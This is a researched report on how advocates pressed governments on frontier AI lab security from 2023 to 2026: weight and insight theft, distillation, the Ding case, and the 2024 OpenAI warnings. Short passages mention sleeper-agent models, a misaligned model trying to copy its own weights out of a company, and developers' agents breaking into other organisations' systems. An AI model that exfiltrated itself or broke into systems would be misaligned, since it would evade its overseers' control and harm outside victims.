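# Advocacy for frontier AI lab security in government policy, 2023 to 2026

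## Frontier lab security and the people who press governments on it

Frontier lab security is the protection of the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers, or labs) against theft and sabotage. It covers the models, the knowledge used to build them, the computers that train and run them, and the people with access to any of these. Since 2023, a loose collection of research institutes, campaigners, contractors and former lab employees has pressed governments to get involved, especially in the United States. Many of these advocates are worried about the safety of advanced AI.

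### What a developer has to protect

Most of the debate concerns a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer. They are a good target because training a model is expensive and running a stolen one is cheap by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs computing power, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, and might work that out from the weights themselves. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy a little easier to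 notice or block.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, take up far less space than its weights. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, includes among them the design of a network, the methods for training and tuning it, and the techniques that make it cheap to run. Some of the most valuable insights are also the smallest. Participants in the study's workshop thought an idea like the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a party conversation. Such ideas matter because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen insights can improve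 every model a thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. To use the insights, though, the thief must already have chips, data and capable engineers.

An intruder in a developer's training systems could also alter a model instead of copying it. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and badly later. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, warned that China could use such methods against models meant for American defence or infrastructure, but it cited no case of a state doing so. The same systems hold models that the public never sees, and a thief who took certain of these would have no safeguards to remove. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about internal models, lists versions without safeguards, which companies keep for safety tests,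 and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave.

Staff access is another security concern. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Employees often used the room to discuss confidential research and product plans, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. He is charged with trying to intercept oral communications, and the case has not yet been tried. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) noted that the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. An audio recorder could not have copied terabytes of weights, but it could have captured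 a research insight discussed in the room.

### Criminals, insiders and states

OpenAI's statement on the arrest named insiders, cybercriminals and nation states as the attackers its security programme has to stop, and most of the literature uses a similar list. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. It matches these classes with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Criminal syndicates and insiders are in the same class. They work quite differently, but a company has to invest about as much to hold off either.

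The types overlap in practice, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence of this kind and to carelessness in conversation and at conferences. The 2024 study's interviewees also broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they agreed much less about what the best-equipped states can do. Many of the national security experts among them said that most operations by such states never become public. If that is right, the public record understates the threat by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

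### Four things that go by the name "AI security"

Weight theft means obtaining a model's weight files without permission. Alper reported for Reuters in autumn 2026 that few cases had come to light (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own large models, but it becomes a security matter when a competitor does it against the developer's terms of use. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing so on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) estimates that the companies had extracted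 billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, through developers' ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. Policy judgments are better made separately for distillation and weight theft, because securing the weights does not hinder a customer who sends millions of questions, and checks on customers do not hinder a thief who is already on the server.

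Misuse is when someone does harm with a model that its developer has released. For example, The Cipher Brief mentioned Anthropic's announcement that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. The hackers did not need to steal Claude. Developers defend against misuse with the model's own refusals, monitoring of its use, and rules about who may have an account.

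The fourth meaning covers a model that acts outside the limits its developer set, without a human attacker. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares such a model working inside a government agency to a disloyal employee, and argues that the two risks can be functionally indistinguishable. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems. This meaning overlaps with theft because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Limits on how much data can leave the network, which Anthropic has described adopting, would hinder both the model and a human thief.

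### Why safety advocates care

Safety advocates have reasons to want better lab security that go beyond the company's losses. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them, but someone who runs stolen weights on private machines avoids the monitoring and can train the refusals away. Advocates also fear that a stolen lead would speed up a race. On dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. That lead gives American developers some time to slow down and test a dangerous model, and theft could erase it overnight. In letters to five developers, reported by Alper, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned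 that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger humanity and that China could wipe out the American lead with a click.

These reasons do not settle how much protection is justified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether the spread of general AI techniques does more good than harm, and they take no side. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), also for RAND, uses a stylised economic framework and concludes that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not permanently contain AI's spread. The race argument also poses a problem for safety advocates, because an official who hears that the lead is small and valuable may decide to guard it, to go faster, or both. David Sacks, when he was President Trump's AI adviser, also started from a lead of a few months, and he concluded that "every month counts".

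### Who does the pressing

Research institutes supply most of the technical material. RAND's 2024 report was based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies, so the companies it proposed to protect had considerable influence on how it defined protection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works more directly on regulation. Its *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposed that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that they share signs of insider threat mainly with regulators, in confidence. Some of the vocabulary comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose 2020 paper *The AI Triad*, by Ben Buchanan, is RAND's source for the division of AI progress into computing power, data and algorithms.

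Policy groups turn such material into requests that officials and legislators can act on. These groups include the Institute for Progress (IFP), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and, from outside the safety movement, the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump administration officials founded. The latter's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that security standards at frontier developers are needed for adoption, because businesses and agencies will hold back from using AI agents they cannot trust.

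Gladstone AI, a company, studied AI risk under a US government contract. According to the Washington Times (2024), its investigators found minimal security measures in the industry and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Some of this evidence is thin. One story, about a laboratory security official who did not worry about Chinese theft, came from an insider who had passed on someone else's conversation.

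Several former OpenAI staff spoke from direct experience in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, did so later. In a podcast summarised in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. He also called for mandatory background checks. NDTV reported no evidence for his estimate.

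Developers also lobby on their own behalf, and they have conflicting interests. They want warnings and help from the government because theft would deprive them of their product. But strict security would slow their work and perhaps drive away staff, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the higher security levels to limit researchers' travel and communication. So far the companies have mostly made rules for themselves. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends programmes to detect insider threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that in each policy it studied the developer promised stronger protection of weights as models became more dangerous.

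The types overlap, and some of the people involved have a commercial interest. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, which presents the report on its website in *Securing AI Model Weights*. An AI security company gains when governments ask for more AI security, though that does not make the analysis wrong.

### A scale for what governments commit to

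The requests differ greatly in how binding they would be. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief asked federal agencies for voluntary guidelines, IAPS wants reports to regulators, and Coxon wants compulsory vetting. The scale below sorts policies by strength of commitment. It was created for this report, and no government or institute uses it officially.

| Step | Commitment | What a developer has to do |
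|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study | Nothing, while an agency gathers facts or comments |
| 2 | Voluntary pledge or guidance | Nothing that anyone can enforce |
| 3 | Disclosure duty | Tell the public or a regulator how it protects itself |
| 4 | Contract or licence condition | Meet a security standard if it wants the contract or licence |
| 5 | Binding minimum | Meet a security standard by law |
| 6 | Independently checked minimum | Meet the legal standard and let an outsider verify it |

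A hypothetical law that required every frontier developer to publish a yearly description of how it protects its weights would score 3. A company with weak security could comply by describing it honestly, and any improvement would have to come from embarrassment, or from customers and investors who read the description. If the legislature also required every developer to adopt a list of specific measures, the law would score 5. It would score 6 only if someone other than the developer had to test whether the measures work.

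The grade measures how firmly a policy binds, not how much it improves security. A demanding defence contract at step 4 may improve security more than a weak legal minimum at step 5, although it applies only to companies that want the contract. A bill that no legislature has passed binds nobody, even if its text is strict.

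## Evidence on theft from AI developers

Advocates of these commitments have to show that theft is a real danger. A criminal trial has tested some of their evidence, and developers have disclosed some. Much of the rest comes from anonymous interviews, which are the source of the most alarming claims, and experts' estimates of what a capable attacker could do. The best-documented theft involved chip and software designs rather than model weights.

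### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the computer systems that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the secrets in those files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card that links its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department did not mention model weights.

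According to The Wire China, which followed the trial, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. He took more than 14,000 pages this way, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. Meanwhile he was looking for work in China. Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer in June 2022, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build AI supercomputers.

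Google took about 19 months to discover the extent of the copying. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed 66 uploaded files, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. Ding, who was in China, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case without learning about the thousands of other pages. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about a presentation in Beijing where Ding had advertised his work on Google's systems to investors. Google then searched the activity logs from his laptop and found the rest.

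At the trial, Google's security staff explained why they had missed the theft. Their software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Ding's copying and pasting also removed details, such as a document's author and folder, that one of their tools used to recognise confidential material. While Ding was abroad, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office, and Google did not notice that Ding's laptop was connecting from China.

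A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that they had not proved this and threw out those seven convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished the uploads by April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in government money came from the following autumn, when he applied to a state talent programme and courted state-owned companies. By then, the judge wrote, he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

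On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

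In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

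Advocates can fairly cite the case as proof that one employee with an ordinary laptop could take valuable designs from a very well-resourced company, but it is weaker evidence of theft by the Chinese state. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. His lawyer argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

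Ding could have passed on what he knew in conversation, which software that monitors files would not catch. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's software group about Google's internal library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after a person left the job.

His case is also a poor guide to how often more careful thieves succeed. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant. Careless thieves are easier to catch, so they probably make up a larger share of court cases than of thefts. Charges alone can also overstate the amount of theft. The Justice Department brought a series of mostly failed prosecutions against US academics of Chinese origin under the "China Initiative", which the Biden administration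 ended in 2022.

### What developers have disclosed

A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing theft, so its own admission is good evidence, but developers have made few such admissions. A 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. Alper wrote that few thefts of model weights were known. In its appeal for government help, The Cipher Brief cited two incidents at AI developers, the OpenAI breach and the Ding case, and neither is a confirmed theft of weights.

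Developers have been more open about distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, but this is not evidence that model weights were stolen.

Developers have also admitted to break-ins by their own AI agents. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, Alper reported that Meta and Google had seen similar behaviour from their agents. Developers are therefore willing to report some embarrassing failures, although in those break-ins an outside victim might have gone public anyway. By contrast, if a thief copies a developer's weights, the developer still has the originals and may be the only other party that knows about the theft.

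In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their companies' model weights. He also asked what defences they had against such theft. He argued that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

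The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and no public reply to Khanna has emerged. They do not have to answer him, because his party is in the minority in the House and he cannot issue a subpoena on his own. The letters therefore belong at step 1 of the scale. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed.

### Gladstone AI's interviews

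Gladstone AI has relayed a much stronger claim, that states were already stealing model weights regularly. The claim comes from work that began in November 2022, when the State Department commissioned a report on AI risk from Gladstone, then a four-person firm, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*.

For their action plan, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spoke with more than 200 people over 13 months, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, security experts, AI safety organisations and contacts at the frontier labs. According to a notice on the first page, the views are not those of the State Department. *Defense in Depth* warns that competition is pushing developers to neglect security, and that someone could steal an advanced model and use it against the United States. For the warning about theft, the executive summary cites an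 earlier survey by the same authors.

Gladstone AI's recommendations went far beyond lab security. The executive branch would first impose temporary safeguards on developers and export controls on the AI supply chain. Congress would then create an agency to make rules and license AI development, and would establish criminal and civil liability for harm. After that, an international agency would monitor compliance across countries. Gladstone illustrated the plan with rules designed so that anyone starting from scratch would need at least 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4. Security standards written into the licences would be at step 4 of the scale, and rules binding every developer would be at step 5. Edouard Harris said in a company release that the founders had been somewhat sceptical of regulation until lab insiders changed their minds.

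Harris and Harris (2025) make the claim about stolen weights in the firm's second study, *America's Superintelligence Project*, and attribute it to lab insiders interviewed during the earlier investigation. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. For the new study, the Harrises interviewed over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, and data centre builders. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses.

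The Harrises concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. They warned that data centres depend on Chinese components that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage. One attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Harrises wrote that most labs had improved their security somewhat since the first study, but not enough to stay ahead of Chinese operations.

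Much of the second study covers what a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would need. The Harrises recommended a new data centre with security designed in from the start, counterintelligence operations to disrupt rival projects, and oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could control the technology. They argued the government could take some steps immediately, even without a national project.

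Outsiders cannot check the most serious claims. The Harrises name no lab, model or date when they report the theft of weights. Readers cannot tell whether the insiders had seen forensic evidence or only heard rumours, or whether several were describing the same event. The public version also leaves out the details of the $20,000 attack and the name of a lab that a former defence official suspected was badly compromised. Some interviewees were speculating. A former OpenAI researcher who thought the company's leaders knowingly tolerated poor security added that this was "just my guess".

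The sources may have had good reasons to stay anonymous. One former researcher said that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. But anonymity also means that the claim rests on the Harrises' judgment of people nobody else can question. The public incidents they cite in support are much more modest, and none is a confirmed theft of model weights. They include phishing messages to OpenAI employees, the Ding case, and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key by Chinese state-backed hackers, which exposed sensitive data on cloud servers. Before Ding's trial, the Harrises also wrote that he had "siphoned" secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors later offered no evidence that he had done so.

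Advocates have used the second study widely. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, cited it to support calling the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Americans for Responsible Innovation used Gladstone's findings to endorse a lab security bill in MacKenzie's statement *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*. MacKenzie wrote only that attackers could steal model weights, which is easier to defend than the claim that they regularly do.

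### Expert estimates

Expert estimates mostly concern what attackers could do. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* judged that data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. MacKenzie cited independent experts who think the United States is years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced states. According to The Cipher Brief, some experts believe that today's commercial security products cannot protect any internet-connected system from a state.

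Attacks on other organisations make these estimates plausible. The Cipher Brief pointed to Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies, and to a 150% rise in China-related activity that the security firm CrowdStrike found in 2024. If these organisations could not keep state hackers out, AI developers probably cannot count on doing so either. But none of this evidence shows how many thefts AI developers have suffered, because a company can be vulnerable without having been robbed.

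### Why so few thefts are public

The short public record could mean that thefts are rare, that developers fail to detect them, or that those who know about them keep quiet. According to The Washington Times, the lab security official in Gladstone's second-hand story concluded that thefts were rare because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. Jeremie Harris objected that a thief would not necessarily reveal what it had stolen. A similar Chinese model would not prove theft of the weights either, since distillation can also produce a resemblance.

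The distillation campaigns offer some better evidence that weight theft is rare. Chinese companies would have less reason to send millions of requests to American models if they already had the weights. But this is a weak inference, because an intelligence agency might steal weights without sharing them with commercial developers, or the stolen weights might be from older models.

The Ding case supports the second explanation, poor detection. Google had the relevant logs and still needed an outsider's tip. But this failure does not directly show how often theft of weights would be detected, because Ding took documents, which are much smaller and easier to hide.

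There is also some evidence that developers do not always disclose breaches promptly. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach about a year after it happened. Google, by contrast, referred Ding to the FBI about a week after the tip, and prosecutors made the charges public two months after that. A developer that lost its weights might stay quiet because it worried about how customers and investors would react, and an intelligence agency that discovered the theft might do so to protect its sources.

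A simple formula shows why the public record cannot settle the matter:

public cases = thefts × share detected × share of detected thefts disclosed

If one theft of weights were public, it might be the only one that had occurred, or developers might have detected four of 20 thefts and disclosed one of those four. The need for government action would be very different in the two cases.

Better data could separate these possibilities. To estimate the share of thefts detected, a developer could hire testers to try to steal a decoy file the size of a real model, and record how often its staff noticed. It could also report how many past incidents its own alarms caught and how many it learned of from outsiders. To estimate the share disclosed, a government agency could collect incident reports in confidence and compare their number with the number of public cases.

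The total number of intrusions is harder to estimate. Biologists face a similar problem when they cannot catch every animal in a population, so they take two samples and look at the overlap. If developers know of 10 intrusions, intelligence agencies independently know of 10, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If only one is on both lists, the estimate rises to 100. The method works poorly with small numbers and would miss any operation stealthy enough to escape both groups.

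Khanna's letters asked the companies for the first list. If a company answers that it knows of no attempts at theft, Khanna will also need to know how well it can detect them. The Cipher Brief's proposal that intelligence agencies identify state efforts to target developers could help produce the second list.

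## Former OpenAI employees' security warnings in 2024

In 2024 two former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, said publicly that the company protected its technology badly. A company's own engineers may know of weaknesses that a list of known intrusions would miss because nobody has exploited them yet. Other insiders who spoke out in the same months mostly wanted the freedom to criticise their employers.

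### The 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's memo

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of that report, attributes the account to two anonymous people who knew about the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the hacker took algorithmic insights but not model weights.

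Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The two sources said the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not see a national security problem, because they thought the hacker was acting privately and they knew of no link to a foreign government. They made that judgment without help from law enforcement, which might have known more about the hacker. Even if they were right, the breach is embarrassing, because a lone outsider probably belongs near the bottom of RAND's five classes of attacker.

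Some employees worried that China could do the same. Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager who worked on the safety of future models, sent OpenAI's board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the human resources department had given him a formal warning over the memo, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Futurism reported that, by his account, the department called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive".

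OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous autumn.

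In June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on the preparedness, safety and security measures developers would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, NDTV reported. According to Transformer, OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denied, and he said the company had also told him that his warning to the board was a reason for firing him. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that it disagreed with many of the things he had since said about its work.

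The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. He added that Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign may also have caused friction. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the memo, the shared document and the company's records, but OpenAI accepts that he raised security concerns while he worked there. The cause of his dismissal matters mainly because employees who think a colleague was fired for warning the board may keep their own warnings to themselves.

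### "Lock Down the Labs"

On 4 June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he treated protecting model weights and protecting algorithmic insights as separate problems with different deadlines.

Aschenbrenner thought the weights of 2024's models were not worth much to China. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, similarly told the Times that month that her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Aschenbrenner feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself, because a thief could run many copies of it, use them to build still better models, and wipe out the American lead. Protection against a capable state would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take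 years to develop, so he wanted developers to start at once.

Insights needed protection immediately, in his view, because researchers were already working out the methods behind those later models. He assumed that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2. This is close to the estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, since halving every eight months works out at a factor of about 2.8 a year. At his rate, the gain after *n* years is:

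gain = 10^(*n*/2)

This is a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four, which matches his estimate that well-kept secrets could give the same advantage as 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

The higher figures depend on Chinese researchers discovering little for themselves. If they independently made half as much progress, measured in orders of magnitude, the four-year advantage would fall from 100-fold to 10-fold. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI scientists and engineers were genuinely innovative, and that China was able to follow American companies quickly for both legitimate and illegitimate reasons (Toner 2026).

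Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to AI labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers between teams. He also wrote that staff kept material on easily hacked online services and talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He knew OpenAI first-hand, but some of what he wrote about the industry came from friends and rumours. His best documentary evidence concerned Google DeepMind, which had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 and, he reported, placed itself at 0.

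He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese and said his "own assumption" was that China was downloading all their research every night. War on the Rocks repeated the Swiss cheese comparison in 2025.

Aschenbrenner thought that AI developers could guard against ordinary economic espionage by copying secretive trading firms. People had told him that they could ruin such a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, but the firms mostly keep their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

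Defending against a determined state would require much more. He proposed data centres for training and running models that would be cut off from outside networks and have physical security like that of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for handling classified information. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep testing the defences by trying to break in.

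Aschenbrenner believed that developers could manage this only with government help, because companies cannot vet their staff as intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks, or draw on what intelligence agencies know. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights from a developer that ran a crash security programme alone, and that getting the probability below 10% would more or less take a government project. Such a project would fall outside the six-step scale, which grades what governments require of private companies. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he could not properly specify the measures himself and recommended RAND's 2024 report as the best public source.

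Some people objected that heavy security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that a lab that slowed down by 10% on its own might lose to its competitors, but if every lab did so, the country would keep its advantage, which would grow at 90% of the old speed, instead of having it stolen. This argument favours binding rules over voluntary pledges if the slowdown is about 10%, but *Lock Down the Labs* offers no evidence for that figure. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that state-proof security would slow research "a lot", including research on safety. The post cites Aschenbrenner for its claim that AI companies are far from having such security, so it does not independently confirm what he said.

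He supported secrecy with an example from nuclear physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made an error in his own graphite measurements and had no published result to check them against, so the German project turned to heavy water and never recovered. The example shows that withholding one result can be valuable, but the secrecy worked because Bothe also made a mistake, which a government cannot plan for.

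Other writers criticized Aschenbrenner's premises. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that his case for imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Longer timelines would allow more time for the slow work of securing model weights, but would do less to weaken the case for guarding insights, which a thief can use straight away. *Against Aschenbrenner* made a more basic criticism from within the safety community, arguing that his description of AI as a matter of national survival made the dangerous race he predicted more likely. Aschenbrenner saw security as a way to make the race less dangerous, because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave time for safety work. But *Lock Down the Labs* says little about how to make officials use a secure lead for safety.

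He also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The prediction is hard to check because he did not name a breakthrough, and a successful theft might remain secret. Fast progress in China would not prove him right, for the reasons Toner gave.

### The Right to Warn letter

On the day the essays came out, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The other six stayed anonymous, and four of those were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

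The signatories of Right to Warn asked companies to commit to four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through the financial stake they had already earned.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It would also let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
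- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories warned of inequality, manipulation, misinformation and loss of control over autonomous AI. Their proposals would not have made a model harder to steal. Their closest reference to lab security was a statement that companies hold private information about "the adequacy of their protective measures", which could include defences against theft.

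The signatories' requests conflict slightly with Aschenbrenner's. He wanted closer monitoring of staff and stricter limits on what they could share, while the signatories wanted staff to have more ways to take information outside the company. They tried to limit the security risk by exempting trade secrets and accepting that employees should use an anonymous channel first, once a suitable one existed. A confidential line to a regulator would probably satisfy both sides, because an engineer could report a security flaw without revealing it to potential thieves.

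All four principles were voluntary commitments by companies, which would put them at step 2 of the scale if they concerned security. They don't, but they affect how much outsiders can learn about it. Saunders later told senators that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to disparage the company, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. Employees who signed could not tell people that the agreement existed.

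### Letters to OpenAI and its response

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint they had filed alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. The Times revealed the breach three days later, and Congress soon took up both the agreements and the breach.

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent Altman a letter on 22 July with 12 questions, two of them about lab security (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators asked whether employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity, and what the company was doing to stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing "an AI model, research, or intellectual property". They cited the Times report on the breach as their reason for asking about theft. The other questions were about safety research, outside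 testing, monitoring and the treatment of critics.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a safety group, immediately supported the senators' letter and called for comprehensive legislation. Its *US Senators Demand AI Safety Disclosure From OpenAI* (2024) linked the letter to staff claims that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests, rather than to the breach.

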